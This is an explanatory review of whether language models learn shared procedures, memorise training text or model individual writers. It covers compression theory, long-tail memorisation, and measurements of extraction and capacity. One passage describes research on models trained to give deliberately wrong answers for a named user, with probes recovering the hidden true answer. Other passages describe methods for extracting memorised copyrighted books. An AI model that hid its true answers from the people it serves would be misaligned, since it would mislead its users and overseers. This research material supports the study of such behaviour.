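# Do large language models learn shared reasoning, memorise their training text, or model individual writers?

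## What would count as shared reasoning, as memorisation and as modelling an individual?

A large language model is a computer program that predicts text, and chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on one. It is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, which developers tune on an enormous body of writing until the network can predict well how a passage continues. Millions of people wrote that text, and they know different things, disagree about facts and make different mistakes. The trained model can answer questions, write code and solve maths problems, and researchers have long argued over what it has learned that lets it do so.

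A large language model may have stored many passages, which it reproduces more or less altered. It may have learned procedures, such as how to add two numbers, that work the same way whoever is writing. Or it may have learned to infer what kind of person wrote a text and to predict what that person would write next, errors included. A single model can do all three, even within one line of arithmetic, though people often argue as if these were rival explanations.

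### How a model predicts and learns

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) defines a language model as a conditional distribution, p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁), which assigns a probability to every token that could come next, given the tokens so far. To produce a sentence, a program draws one token from this distribution, adds it to the text and repeats.

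Pretraining is the long first stage of training. The training program takes a stretch of real text, looks up the probability the model gave to the token that came next, and adjusts the network to raise that probability. This reduces a penalty called the cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of that probability, averaged over the data. According to *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025), the model's predictions should converge on the true conditional distribution of the data, given enough data, a flexible enough network and successful optimisation.

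A model that has had only this training is called a base model. In post-training, developers train it further on dialogues between a user and an assistant. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes how this stage at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, reinforces helpful and accurate responses and makes harmful or inaccurate ones less likely. Developers may also use reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error with a score, on tasks with checkable answers.

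A model's parameters, or weights, are the numbers that training adjusts. They stay fixed once training ends, and whatever the model keeps from its data is stored in them. Activations are the numbers the model computes while it processes a particular text. The parameters can store only a limited amount. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model with 8 billion parameters, about 32 gigabytes on disk, trained on 15 trillion tokens of text, about 7 terabytes. The text is more than two hundred times the size of the model, so the model cannot store all of it word for word, though it could store a good deal.

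### The three possibilities

Current work mostly considers two possibilities. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026), a typical example, describes research on whether models solve problems by generalisable computation or by retrieving memorised patterns. Modelling an individual author can involve either, so it needs its own definition.

Memorisation here means information that a model holds about particular training texts beyond what general knowledge of the data would supply. Morris and colleagues imagine a training text that contains the question "What is 2¹⁰⁰?" and its 31-digit answer. A model that gives those digits may have stored them or may have done the multiplication, so reproducing a text does not by itself prove memorisation. They use this idea to measure memorisation in bits, which the section on how much models memorise discusses.

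Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Reasoning*, define memorisation more narrowly, by behaviour, as near-exact reproduction of a sequence seen before, which usually fails once the wording changes more than slightly. They also say that relying on memory is sometimes appropriate. One question in MMLU, a widely used set of exam questions, requires knowing the name of the fallacy of treating a lack of evidence as proof. Someone who had never met the term "appeal to ignorance" could hardly derive it.

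A shared reasoning structure is a procedure that the model stores once and reuses across writers, topics and wordings. Marks and colleagues give the example of correctly continuing a worked solution of 347 × 28, which requires the algorithm for multi-digit multiplication. This algorithm is the same for every competent writer.

This sets the bar lower than some researchers would. Nwadike and colleagues reserve the word "reasoning" for a kind of search in which each step depends on the result of the last and the process stops only when it meets some condition, so harder problems take more steps. They rank "comprehension" below this, meaning associations that survive paraphrase but involve no search. For example, a model asked where Sammy might go to find people can pick "populated areas" from the association alone. They argue that a transformer, the network design behind most language models,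 cannot run an open-ended search in a single pass and has to write out intermediate steps. By that standard, adding two small numbers in one pass would hardly count as reasoning. It counts as shared structure here because the question is whether the model uses the same machinery for every writer, but evidence of a shared way of adding is not evidence of open-ended search.

Author modelling means inferring traits of the person who wrote a text (skill, beliefs, habits, identity) and using them to predict what comes next. Andreas gives the example of a text that breaks off just before stating the best evidence that rutabagas are sentient. Few people believe they are, and the belief is presumably false, so a plausible continuation requires guessing what else someone who held it would believe.

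### Prediction as a mixture over writers

A formula puts the three on common ground. Let *a* stand for a possible author of the text. Then

p(next | text) = Σₐ p(a | text) × p(next | text, a)

The first factor is the probability that *a* is the author, given the text so far. The second is the probability that *a* would continue the text in a certain way. Multiplying the two for each possible author and adding up the results gives the overall prediction.

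Each possibility is a claim about these terms. If the model only memorises, each "author" is a single stored document. The first factor picks out the document that began this way, the second gives that document's next word, and the sum gives no prediction for a text with no stored match. If the model uses only shared reasoning, the second factor is the same for every author, at least where the procedure applies. It can then be taken outside the sum, and because the first factors add up to one, the prediction doesn't depend on who is writing. If author modelling matters, the second factor differs between authors, and the first must change as the text provides evidence of who is writing.

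But the formula is a theorem of probability and doesn't describe a mechanism. Pretraining rewards a correct left-hand side, and a network could get that right without computing the two factors separately. *Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model* (2026) describes two ways to model a story set in a bar. The word "bar" can act directly on the probabilities of words much later in the text, or the document can have a hidden context that changes the probabilities throughout. Both are legitimate ways to model the same dependence.

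The hidden variable can also be something other than a person. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) uses an equation of the same form, with a "concept" in place of the author. Its example of a concept is the pattern of a Wikipedia biography, which tends to go from name to nationality to occupation. So a model that infers a hidden variable from its context may be inferring a genre or a task rather than an author, and an experiment on author modelling has to rule that out.

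### The missing carry

Suppose a careful writer puts 47 + 38 = 85, while another always drops the carry from the units column. The second writer adds 7 and 8 to get 15, writes the 5, forgets the 1, adds 4 and 3, and puts 75. If the next problem is 46 + 37, and it appears nowhere in the training data, a model that has only memorised its training text has no stored answer and can at best reuse one from a similar sum. A model that has learned the shared procedure gives 83, while one that is modelling the second writer gives 73.

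In an invented example, nine writers in ten are careful and one in ten always drops the carry. A careful writer drops it by accident once in a hundred sums. With no evidence about the writer, the mixture gives 83 a probability of about 89% as the answer to 46 + 37, and 73 about 11%. Suppose the text already contains the line 47 + 38 = 75. A carry-dropper has a prior probability of 0.1 and is certain to write this line. A careful writer has a prior of 0.9 and would write it one time in a hundred, which gives 0.009. The probability that the writer drops carries is therefore 0.1 / 0.109, or about 92%, and the probability of 73 for 46 + 37 rises to about the same level. A line such as 42 + 35 = 77 would not change the prediction, because it has no carry and both kinds of writer get it right.

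Each further dropped carry multiplies the odds against the careful writer by a hundred. Xie and colleagues prove more generally that, after *n* examples, the weight of a wrong hypothesis relative to the right one scales as exp(n·r), where *r* is the average log-likelihood ratio between them. If the hypotheses differ enough, *r* converges to a negative value and this relative weight shrinks exponentially.

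Education researchers have studied people like the carry-dropper for decades. VanLehn, in *Acquiring Procedural Skills From Lesson Sequences*, uses "bugs" to mean the small, local misconceptions that cause their systematic mistakes. Brown and Van Lehn describe how the diagnostic programs BUGGY and DEBUGGY analysed thousands of students' work and produced a large catalogue of precisely defined subtraction bugs. *MalruleLib* (Chen, Liu and Sonkar, 2026) encodes 101 documented misconceptions as runnable programs, each alongside the correct method. In one, the subtraction equivalent of dropping a carry, the student borrows from the next column but forgets to reduce it, and so gets 408 − 384 = 124.

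Chen and colleagues explain that, in the BUGGY tradition, such an error is a small edit to a correct procedure, which is why the three possibilities can combine. The second writer's arithmetic is ordinary addition with one step left out. Only 45 of the hundred possible pairs of final digits produce a carry, and the two writers agree on the other 55. A model could therefore store one addition procedure, plus a small adjustment that applies when the text suggests that the writer drops carries, rather than a nearly identical procedure for every kind of writer. It might also have memorised 47 + 38 = 85. *The Author-Topic Model for Authors and Documents* (Rosen-Zvi, Griffiths and colleagues, 2012) describes an older statistical model of text that combines shared and individual parts in a similar way. All authors draw on one common stock of topics, and each has a personal mix of them, whereas the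 simpler model used for comparison gives every author a separate distribution over words.

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, built something close to the combined case. In their addition task, the prompt shows a finished sum and a name, and the model marks the sum true or false. They trained the model to answer correctly when the name was Alice, and to accept only sums whose first digit was one too high when the name was Bob. They then fitted probes, simple classifiers that read a model's activations, on Alice's prompts alone. In the middle layers, these probes usually still tracked the correct answer in Bob's prompts, even though the model had been trained to give wrong answers there. Across a dozen tasks, the best method recovered 89% of the gap between truthful and untruthful prompts, on a standard measure of how well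 a classifier separates true from false. This is consistent with shared knowledge that the model adjusts for Bob in later layers. It is weaker evidence about ordinary models, because the researchers trained the quirk into the model and the prompt named the writer, so the model did not have to infer who was writing.

Real students are also less consistent than the example assumes. VanLehn reports "bug migration", in which one bug replaces another over a short period. A model that kept using a student's old rule after such a change would predict the wrong errors.

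### Two senses of modelling an individual

Marks and colleagues write that continuing a speech by Barack Obama requires modelling Obama, and continuing a web forum thread requires modelling its participants. The two tasks differ in where the information about the person comes from. The training data contains a lot about Obama, and what the language model learned about him is stored in its parameters before it reads the prompt. A forum participant may not appear in the training data at all, in which case the model must infer what it can about them from the thread and represent it in its activations.

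In the formula, the first sense means getting p(next | text, a) right for one particular *a*, identified by name. The second means getting p(a | text) right when no name is available. A model might do well at one and badly at the other. The first sense overlaps with memorisation, because a model can imitate a famous speaker partly by reciting. The second overlaps with shared reasoning, because inferring a person's habits from a few lines is a general procedure that also works on people who don't appear in the training text.

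Andreas isolates the second sense with a toy encyclopedia. Some of its authors believe one set of propositions, some believe another, and some believe everything in both, contradictions included. Each article has one author and carries no label. The encyclopedia as a whole is incoherent, but an article by an author of the first type never strays into the second set, so a good predictor has to infer from the opening lines which type is writing. (Whether trained models do this is the subject of a later section.)

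A model may infer the type of author who wrote a text without modelling the individual. In *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) call a single source an agent and a cluster of similar agents a persona. The BBC and the *New York Times*, for example, might share a persona because of their common beliefs and formal style. A model that has placed a writer among careful, formal sources has done some author modelling. To show that it models the individual, a test would have to show that it can distinguish between two writers of the same type.

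Post-training makes all such tests harder to interpret. Anthropic's *The persona selection model* proposes that pretraining teaches a distribution over personas, and that post-training gives more weight to those that would respond as the developers want. If so, a chatbot that answers 83 to everyone may still contain a good model of the writer who drops the carry, but give it very little weight. The paper expresses less confidence that this account is complete, or that it will still fit as post-training grows longer and more intensive.

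### Kinds of evidence

A correct answer settles little, because 83 could come from storage or from a procedure. Familiarity blurs the line further. Nwadike and colleagues suggest that a model which has seen three school-maths questions may still need to reason through the fourth, while one that has seen ten thousand may manage the next by something like muscle memory. Researchers therefore look for evidence of other kinds:

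- Mathematical theory can show whether the training objective itself favours one of the three.
- Extraction tests give the model the opening of a known text and check whether it continues word for word, as *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) does with the first 40% of familiar riddles.
- Membership inference tries to judge from a model's behaviour whether a given text was in its training data.
- Scaling studies vary the size of the model and the amount of data and measure how much the model stores about particular texts.
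- Records of training show whether success on unseen cases arrives together with success on the training examples or only later.
- Influence functions estimate how an answer would change if one training document had carried more or less weight, which can separate documents that contain the answer from documents that demonstrate the method.
- Altered problems change the numbers or the wording of a question and check whether the model still gives the old answer, as in *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026).
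- Probes test whether activations carry a piece of information, such as the correct sum or the writer's likely mistake.
- Causal interventions change the activations or weights and watch the output, which is the only way to learn whether the model uses what a probe finds.
- Circuit studies trace the connected parts that carry out a computation and check whether the same parts serve different writers and wordings.
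- Comparisons between separately trained models, or between languages within one model, look for the same structure arising more than once.
- Student-modelling tests such as that of Chen and colleagues show the model one wrong answer and score its prediction of the same student's answer to a different problem.
- Identification and imitation tests ask a model to recognise a particular person's writing or to reproduce that person's views and style.

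## Does learning to predict text favour one of the three?

Memorising a passage, working out a sum and guessing who is writing can all help a model predict the next token. A common argument, which is partly right, holds that pretraining still favours shared reasoning, because predicting text well amounts to describing it briefly, and a brief description of many people's writing would include what they have in common only once. But the argument doesn't rule out memorisation or author modelling, and it describes an ideal that a real training run may not reach.

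### Prediction as compression

Compressing a text means encoding it in fewer bits so that a decoder can recover the original exactly. Any predictor can do this by a method called arithmetic coding. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the method with the string AIXI. The coder starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it among the possible first letters in proportion to their probabilities. A has a probability of 0.45, so the coder keeps an interval 0.45 wide. It then divides this interval among the possible second letters in the same way. I has a probability of 0.6 after A, which leaves an interval 0.27 wide. The less probable a letter is, the more it narrows the interval. The finished code is a binary number that identifies the final interval.

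A text with probability *p* ends in an interval of width *p*, and identifying that interval takes about log₂(1/*p*) binary digits. The pretraining loss, summed over the text and measured in bits, is also log₂(1/*p*). Mazor, Morgan and Pass (2026), in *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression*, put the difference between the code's length and this loss at no more than 2 bits for a whole text of any length, so lowering the loss shortens the code.

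Delétang and colleagues used Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, to compress a billion bytes of English Wikipedia to 8.3% of their original size, compared with 32.3% for gzip, a standard compression program. Chinchilla was trained on text, but it also compressed patches of photographs to less than half their size, which PNG, a format designed for images, did not. A network with 3.2 million parameters that the researchers trained only on Wikipedia more than doubled the size of the same patches. Chinchilla could hardly have compressed photographs by recalling stored passages. The researchers attribute its success to in-context learning, in which a model picks up patterns in a sequence while processing it, though they acknowledge that the training text might have included a few encoded images.

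Turning a compressor into a predictor is harder. Mazor and colleagues prove that it works when the compressor is monotone, meaning that its codes keep the texts in alphabetical order. Without that condition, it can fail badly if one-way functions exist, as cryptographers widely believe. These functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse. For example, a file might list random passwords, each preceded by its hash, a scrambled version computed with a one-way function. A compressor can store only the passwords and recompute the hashes. A language model reads from left to right, so it can't predict the hash, and seeing the hash doesn't help it predict the password. The shortest description of a text may therefore rely on structure that no practical next-token predictor can use.

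### One procedure for ten thousand writers

The step from short codes to shared procedures comes from the minimum description length principle, which Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978. On this principle, as *Minimum Description Length Revisited* (2019) explains, the best explanation of some data is the one that gives the shortest description of them. In the simplest version, the description has two parts:

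total length = L(model) + log₂(1 / p(data | model))

The first term is the number of bits needed to write down the model, and the second is the number needed to encode the data using the model's predictions. A more complex model reduces the total only if it saves more bits in the second term than it adds to the first.

In an example with invented numbers, 10,000 writers all do sums, and a procedure for addition takes 2,000 bits to write down. A model with a separate procedure for each writer needs 20 million bits. A model could instead store one procedure and give each writer a 5-bit index into a list of 32 habits, one of them correct addition and the rest errors such as dropping the carry. The procedure takes 2,000 bits and the indexes take 50,000. If each of the 31 errors is a 100-bit edit to the correct procedure, the list adds 3,100 bits, for a total of 55,100. The shared scheme is then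 more than 350 times shorter, and it predicts the writers equally well if their habits are on the list.

The model may not need to store the indexes either. If it can infer a writer's habit from the text, it needs only the procedure, the list and a method of inference, and none of these grows with the number of writers. The index still adds to the length of the description, but now through the second term. In the earlier example of the carry-dropper, the first dropped carry takes 3.2 bits to encode and the next only 0.12, because the first largely reveals the writer's habit. A model that ignored who was writing would need 3.2 bits every time. So the shortest description in this example combines shared reasoning with author modelling.

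Compression can also favour memorisation. Suppose a passage takes 500 bits to encode. If it appears only once in the data, storing it in the model saves nothing, because the model grows by as many bits as the encoded data shrinks. If it appears a hundred times, as a licence notice or a famous speech might, storing it saves 49,500 bits, minus the bits needed to indicate where the passage appears.

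Pan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Behaviors via Compression*, work out what the best compressor would store as its size limit increases. It would store syntax first, because syntax recurs in every sentence, then common facts, then rarer ones. Beyond a certain size, only noise remains to be stored, such as which of several wordings a writer happened to choose. Their bound on the excess loss has one part for syntax and one for factual knowledge. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the syntax part shrinks as 1/N, where N is the amount of training data, and the knowledge part as 1/N^(1−α), where α is between 0 and 1 and reflects how the facts are distributed. If α were 0.5, a hundred times as much data would divide the syntax part by 100 and the knowledge part by 10.

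They also trained models of various sizes on facts about individuals, some of whom appeared much more often than others. Small models learned only the most frequent facts, while larger models also learned rarer facts. Even after ample training, each small model failed to learn facts below a certain frequency and made up answers instead. This supports the predicted order for facts. However, their framework does not treat reasoning procedures or authors separately, so it applies to addition only by analogy, because a procedure that helps with everybody's sums is more like syntax than like a rare fact.

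### From the ideal to a trained network

The pretraining loss corresponds only to the second term of the two-part code. It leaves out the size of the model, which can be enormous. Delétang and colleagues calculate that if the compressed file has to include Chinchilla's parameters, at two bytes each, one gigabyte of Wikipedia becomes about 140 gigabytes. They note that a model of this kind would need terabytes of data before it achieved any real compression.

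So nothing in the loss penalises a network for storing the same procedure 10,000 times as long as it has room, and it may well have room. The 20 million bits in the example are 2.5 megabytes, while a model with 8 billion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up 16 gigabytes, or 6,400 times as much. Space becomes tight only when the calculation covers much more of what people write. A thousand procedures of that size for each of a million writers would take 250 gigabytes. (How much a model of a given size can actually store is a matter for measurement, which the next section describes.)

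An ideal predictor would have the missing preference for brevity built in. The Solomonoff predictor, which Delétang and colleagues describe, averages the predictions of every possible program and gives a program of *k* bits a starting weight of 2⁻ᵏ. The shared scheme for addition would therefore start with far more weight than the separate one. But no computer can run this predictor in full. Gradient descent, which trains real networks, repeatedly adjusts the network's weights to lower the current loss and does not search for the shortest program. It can also end in pure memorisation. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, cites an experiment in which image networks reached over 90% accuracy on a large training set with completely random labels, which they could only have memorised.

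However, one way of counting includes the extra information needed while a network is learning, but does not add the size of the network. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) explains it with two people, Alice and Bob, who start with identical untrained networks and the same unlabelled examples. Alice sends Bob the first batch of labels, and both train on it in the same way. She then uses the updated network to encode the second batch, and so on. She never sends the weights, because Bob can rebuild them. The length of her whole message is the sum of the losses on each batch before the networks trained on it. Subtracting the finished network's loss on the same labels gives the regret, which is roughly the extra information Alice had to send because the networks were still learning.

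A single pass of pretraining works in much the same way, since the network predicts each batch of text before training on it. By this measure, separate procedures do worse than a shared one because the network would have to learn each from a single person's sums, and most people publish very few. A shared procedure improves with everybody's sums, so it starts to lower the loss much sooner. This seems a better reason to expect sharing than lack of space, but it doesn't establish that sharing happens. Yang and colleagues found that regret tracked the gap between performance on training data and on new data, with correlations of 0.9 or higher, but they tested this on two collections of small images, not on text. They also say that researchers still dispute whether Occam's razor, the preference for simpler explanations, holds for networks large enough to memorise their training sets.

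### Rare cases that no rule predicts

Feldman argues that a learner sometimes has to memorise to do well on new cases. He studies classification, in which a program learns to label examples. He treats each class as a mixture of subpopulations. The class "bird", for example, contains many species, photographed from various angles and in different surroundings. A few subpopulations are common and a great many are rare, a pattern he calls a long tail. A large training set will therefore contain exactly one example from each of many subpopulations.

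Such an example may be an outlier, from a subpopulation so rare that it will hardly ever appear again. Or it may be merely atypical, from a subpopulation that makes up about one in *n* cases, where *n* is the size of the training set. Memorising the example's label is useful only if it is atypical, because the label then helps with the rest of its subpopulation. With only one example, the learner cannot tell which kind it has, so it must memorise outliers too to be sure of memorising the atypical examples.

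The central theorem puts a price on refusing:

expected error ≥ lowest achievable error + τ₁ × (expected number of once-seen examples the learner gets wrong)

Here τ₁ is the average frequency of a case, given that it appeared exactly once in the training set. Feldman works this out for 50,000 samples from 50,000 possible cases whose frequencies follow Zipf's law, so that the second most common case is half as frequent as the most common, the third a third as frequent, and so on. About 17% of the samples appear once. Each of these that the learner gets wrong adds at least 0.47/*n* to its error rate, and a learner that does not fit these samples has an error rate about 7 percentage points above the best possible. With ten equally common classes, the best possible error rate is about 15%, so the increase is substantial.

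His definition of memorisation fits the one used here. A learner has memorised a label to the extent that it is more likely to give that label when the example is in its training set than when it is trained without the example. The theorem matters most where the rest of the data does not reveal the label, and whether it does is the central question for text. A model that has learned a procedure for addition can answer 46 + 37 without having stored the sum, but it has to store an obscure person's date of birth because no procedure gives it.

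If only one person in the training data makes a certain error in subtraction, it may be a slip that nobody will repeat or a habit that one student in ten thousand shares. By Feldman's reasoning, a model trained to predict as well as possible should memorise the error in either case. Memorising that one document may then help the model predict text by a writer it was not trained on. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorised rare examples can also help when a new case combines them.

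As evidence, Feldman points to training methods with a privacy guarantee strong enough to prevent a model from memorising individual labels. In one comparison, these methods reached 82.7% accuracy on a set of photographed digits, against 92.8% for the same kind of model trained without the guarantee. The gap is consistent with his theory, but private training also adds random noise, which could lower accuracy by itself. Predicting text also differs from assigning one of ten labels. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) calls it unclear how far such theoretical results carry over to more typical datasets. Feldman's argument is best read as a proof that good generalisation can require memorisation, not as an estimate of how much a language model needs to memorise.

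### Predicting a person and being one

Yudkowsky (2023) argues in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* that predicting human text can be much harder than imitating it. (GPT is a series of language models from OpenAI.) A predictor has to give high probability to what a person actually wrote, while an imitator only has to write something that such a person might have written. He says people confuse these two tasks when they assume that a model trained on human text cannot become more capable than the people who wrote it, which is a common assumption.

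Suppose a web page lists products of two primes, each followed by its factors. Whoever made the list only had to choose primes and multiply them, but a predictor sees the product first and would have to factor it, which is much harder. Similarly, scientists write a paper's results section after doing the experiment, while a predictor would have to foresee the results. Predicting a mistake can also be harder than making it. The writer who drops carries needs only one faulty procedure, but a model that predicts that writer needs the faulty procedure, the correct one, and a way to tell from the text which one applies. Yudkowsky suspects that working out exactly who is speaking is harder than speaking as that person. He concludes that it would be surprising if GPTs ended up thinking the way humans do.

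His closing line also rejects the word "simulators", which comes from an earlier essay, *Simulators*, by the pseudonymous writer janus. *Simulators* compares what a model learns to the laws of physics, except that it governs text. The learned rule determines how a text is likely to continue from its present state, and a program applies the rule repeatedly by drawing one token after another. The characters who appear in the text are "simulacra". They can have different goals and abilities while the rule stays the same, just as the same physics governs people and rocks. In *Janus' Simulators*, Scott Alexander retells a story in which a user asked a GPT model a question and got a stupid answer. The user then asked how a super-smart AI would answer the question, and got a smart answer. If the simulator view is right, the first prompt had led the model to continue a less intelligent text.

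The two views are closer than they sound. janus also wrote that something able to predict everyone would be more formidable than anyone it predicted. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay pointed out that "GPT" can refer to the function that turns a prompt into probabilities or to the process of sampling repeatedly from that function. The function is a predictor, and the process can reasonably be called a simulation. Neither word describes the inside of the network, where a rule that covers every character could consist of shared procedures with small adjustments or of a great many separate procedures.

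Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, asked in the comments whether a model's most useful thinking is a means of predicting people's words, or whether the model gets that thinking done by predicting the words of people who reason. The loss function doesn't determine which. He proposed comparing two methods, asking the model to predict the outcome of a news story directly and asking it to predict the words of a person who reasons about the outcome step by step. If the second method gives better answers, some of the model's ability depends on copying steps that people take. Christiano thought each method was better in some ways, since a model has a lot of tacit knowledge about news stories that people lack. He agreed that a sufficiently good predictor would have almost no use for the human steps, but he expected AI to transform the world well before predictors became that good, so the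 question is empirical.

He also doubted that the difficulty of perfect prediction reveals much about a model that is nowhere near perfect. If players of rock paper scissors could see each other's moves in advance, but only encrypted, perfect play would require breaking the encryption. A program that wins a third of its games hasn't broken it, and it would be odd to call its play impressive because perfect play is so hard.

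Jan Kulveit, another commenter, focused on limited resources. A person and a GPT both have limited computation for prediction, so what each learns depends on where that computation reduces error most. The easiest way to predict a systematic mistake is often to reproduce the process that causes it, in this case by running the addition procedure without the carry. A model under tight limits might therefore resemble the person in this respect. Random mistakes are seldom worth the computation, because the model would have to predict lapses of attention for a small gain. If a careful writer drops a carry once in a hundred sums, a model that always gives this slip a probability of 1% loses only 0.08 bits per sum on average, compared with perfect prediction.

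Yudkowsky replied that he had claimed only that human ability is not enough for the task. Kulveit accepted that human ability is not an upper limit, but maintained that comparing the difficulty of the tasks was the wrong way to show it. He expected that GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, had learned some clever algorithms independently because they helped with prediction, and others because human writing already reflected them. A later review of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* said the question was academic by 2024 because developers were also training models on synthetic data and human feedback. But the question still matters for base models, and post-training starts from what they have learned.

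### What the objective leaves open

Training to predict the next token rewards a model for using any information that improves its predictions, so which of the three helps depends on the text. When one procedure gives the right continuation for every writer, knowing who the writer is adds nothing. When writers differ systematically, a model that ignores the differences predicts their text less accurately. When no procedure gives the answer, the model has to have memorised it. The objective also continues to reward better predictions beyond the ability of the people who wrote the text, though this doesn't show that models actually surpass them.

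Two networks could give identical probabilities to every possible text, and so have the same loss, even if one used a single procedure for addition and the other used thousands of near-copies of it. To tell them apart, researchers have to measure how much each network stores, track how it learned, and identify which of its parts produce its predictions.

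## How much of their training text do models memorise?

Language models memorise very little of the average training passage but nearly all of a few passages. The measured limit on how much a model with 8 billion parameters can memorise, spread evenly over 15 trillion training tokens, is about one bit for every 500 tokens. Yet one model with 70 billion parameters has memorised almost all of the first Harry Potter book. Both findings depend on the definition of memorisation, and researchers use at least four.

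### Four definitions

Extraction is the most direct measure of memorisation. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard test, in which researchers take 100 tokens of training text, give the model the first 50 and check whether it continues with exactly the other 50. The model picks its most probable token at every step, so the passage either passes or fails. A newer version calculates how likely the model is to produce the exact continuation when each token is drawn at random according to the model's probabilities, as chatbots usually do. The calculation multiplies the probabilities of the 50 correct tokens. If the model gave each of them a probability of 90%, the continuation would have a probability of only 0.5%. Cooper and colleagues count a passage as extracted if this probability is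 at least 0.1%, which requires an average of about 87% per token.

Tests that count only exact matches miss near copies. In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) give the example of a passage from *The Great Gatsby* that a 13-billion-parameter version of Llama, Meta's family of models, continues exactly 14% of the time. The model's most probable continuation differs slightly from the book, so the standard test would record a failure. Counting two near copies as well raises the total to 36%. On Wikipedia text, allowing near copies raised the share of sequences they could extract from OLMo 2 32B, an open model, from 1.42% to 2.57%.

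Membership inference tests only whether a text was in the training data. The simplest method is to set a cut-off and predict that any text with a loss below it was included. This can work even when the model cannot reproduce the text. In one experiment, Morris and colleagues could identify training passages with a score of 0.97 out of 1, though they could extract none of them.

Counterfactual memorisation extends Feldman's approach to whole texts by comparing models trained with and without a given text. This isolates the effect of the text but requires extra training runs. Morris and colleagues propose a fourth definition, based on compression, and treat the counterfactual one as a special case of it.

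### What a reproduced string proves

Morris and colleagues object that people can prompt a language model to produce almost any string. A model that writes "cat" a thousand times on request hasn't memorised a text that repeats the word a thousand times. Limiting the prompt to the real opening of a passage helps, but the model may still continue correctly because the passage is predictable, as with the digits of 2¹⁰⁰.

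To test how often this happens, they trained small models on web text with all duplicates removed, then prompted them with the first 32 tokens of 64-token passages from that text. When the training set was very small, the models completed every passage. As it grew, the success rate fell but levelled off above zero, at almost exactly the rate for passages the models had never seen. So with enough data, generalisation could account for all the remaining successes.

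However, this explanation hardly works for long stretches of distinctive prose. Cooper and colleagues ran their test on books published in 2025, after the cut-off for Llama 3.1's training data. In one novel, apart from the copyright notice and popular quotations, none of about 62,000 continuations had a probability as high as 10⁻¹³%, twelve orders of magnitude below their threshold. They also tested Phi 4, which was not trained on whole copyrighted books. They could extract only a few famous quotations from a book by Ta-Nehisi Coates, including passages from the King James Bible and a line from a Barack Obama speech, which Phi 4 had probably memorised from other sources. So extracting 50 tokens of unusual prose is strong evidence that the model has stored them, although it doesn't show which copy they came from.

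### Measuring memorisation in bits

The compression-based definition subtracts whatever a model could have predicted anyway. A text with probability *p* takes about log₂(1/*p*) bits to encode. Morris and colleagues encode each training passage once with a reference model, which stands in for general knowledge of the data. They then encode it again with whichever of the reference model and the trained model gives it the higher probability. They call the saving unintended memorisation:

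unintended memorisation = log₂(1 / p_ref) − log₂(1 / max(p_ref, p_model))

If the reference model needs 100 bits to encode a passage and the trained model needs 60, the trained model has memorised 40 bits of it. If the trained model needs 120, it has memorised none. The answer to 2¹⁰⁰ does not count as memorised if the reference model can also work it out. Whatever the trained model has learned about the data but not memorised counts as generalisation.

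Morris and colleagues measured how much a model can store in total by training models on random sequences. Each sequence had 64 tokens, each drawn at random from 2,048 possibilities, so a token carried 11 bits and a sequence 704. Random sequences have no pattern from which to generalise, so a model can predict them better than chance only by memorising them. The models had the same design as GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, but only 100,000 to 20 million parameters. They stored small datasets completely, but with larger datasets the total number of stored bits levelled off. For a model with 6.9 million parameters, the limit was about 25 million bits, equivalent to some 36,000 complete sequences.

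This limit, the model's capacity, was roughly proportional to its size, at about 3.6 bits per parameter. The average was 3.51 for models that stored each parameter in 16 bits (bf16) and 3.83 for those that used 32 bits (fp32), so doubling the precision raised capacity by less than a tenth. The estimate also predicted, with an average error of less than 2%, how much models would store when the researchers changed the sequence length or vocabulary size. An earlier study by Allen-Zhu and Li, using a different method, estimated about 2 bits per parameter.

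Strictly, 3.6 is a lower bound, because training may not find the most efficient way to store the data. But it also comes from very repetitive training. Each model processed about 2 billion sequences, so even with a dataset of 8 million sequences, it trained on each one about 250 times. Even then, it had stored only a little more than half of what the same model stored from smaller datasets, and Morris and colleagues expected further training to narrow the gap. Developers often train on their pretraining data only once, so a real model may well store less about particular texts than its capacity allows.

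### From random strings to web text

The next experiment used FineWeb, a large collection of web pages, cut into sequences of 64 tokens. A model can reduce its loss on this text by learning patterns as well as by memorising. As the dataset grew, unintended memorisation rose until the model reached its capacity, and then fell. Performance on unseen text got worse as the dataset approached the model's capacity and improved quickly once the dataset exceeded it. Researchers call this double descent, because the loss falls, rises and falls again. Morris and colleagues suggest that once a model has no room left for individual passages, it has to share information between them. They connect this to grokking, the delayed change from fitting training examples to solving unseen ones, which the next section covers.

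This is the most direct evidence so far for part of the previous section's argument from brevity. Running short of space seems to make a network shift from storing texts to learning what they have in common. But lower loss on unseen text doesn't show which shared features the model has learned. They might be spelling, grammar, common facts, a way of adding or the habits of certain kinds of writer.

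The fall in memorisation also depends partly on the reference model. For the main comparison, Morris and colleagues used a larger model trained on much more text. A small model that has learned something specific about a passage may still predict it less well than the reference model does, because its general knowledge is worse. The formula then gives zero and does not count the specific information. Any such measurement needs a stand-in for the true distribution of human writing, which no one has access to.

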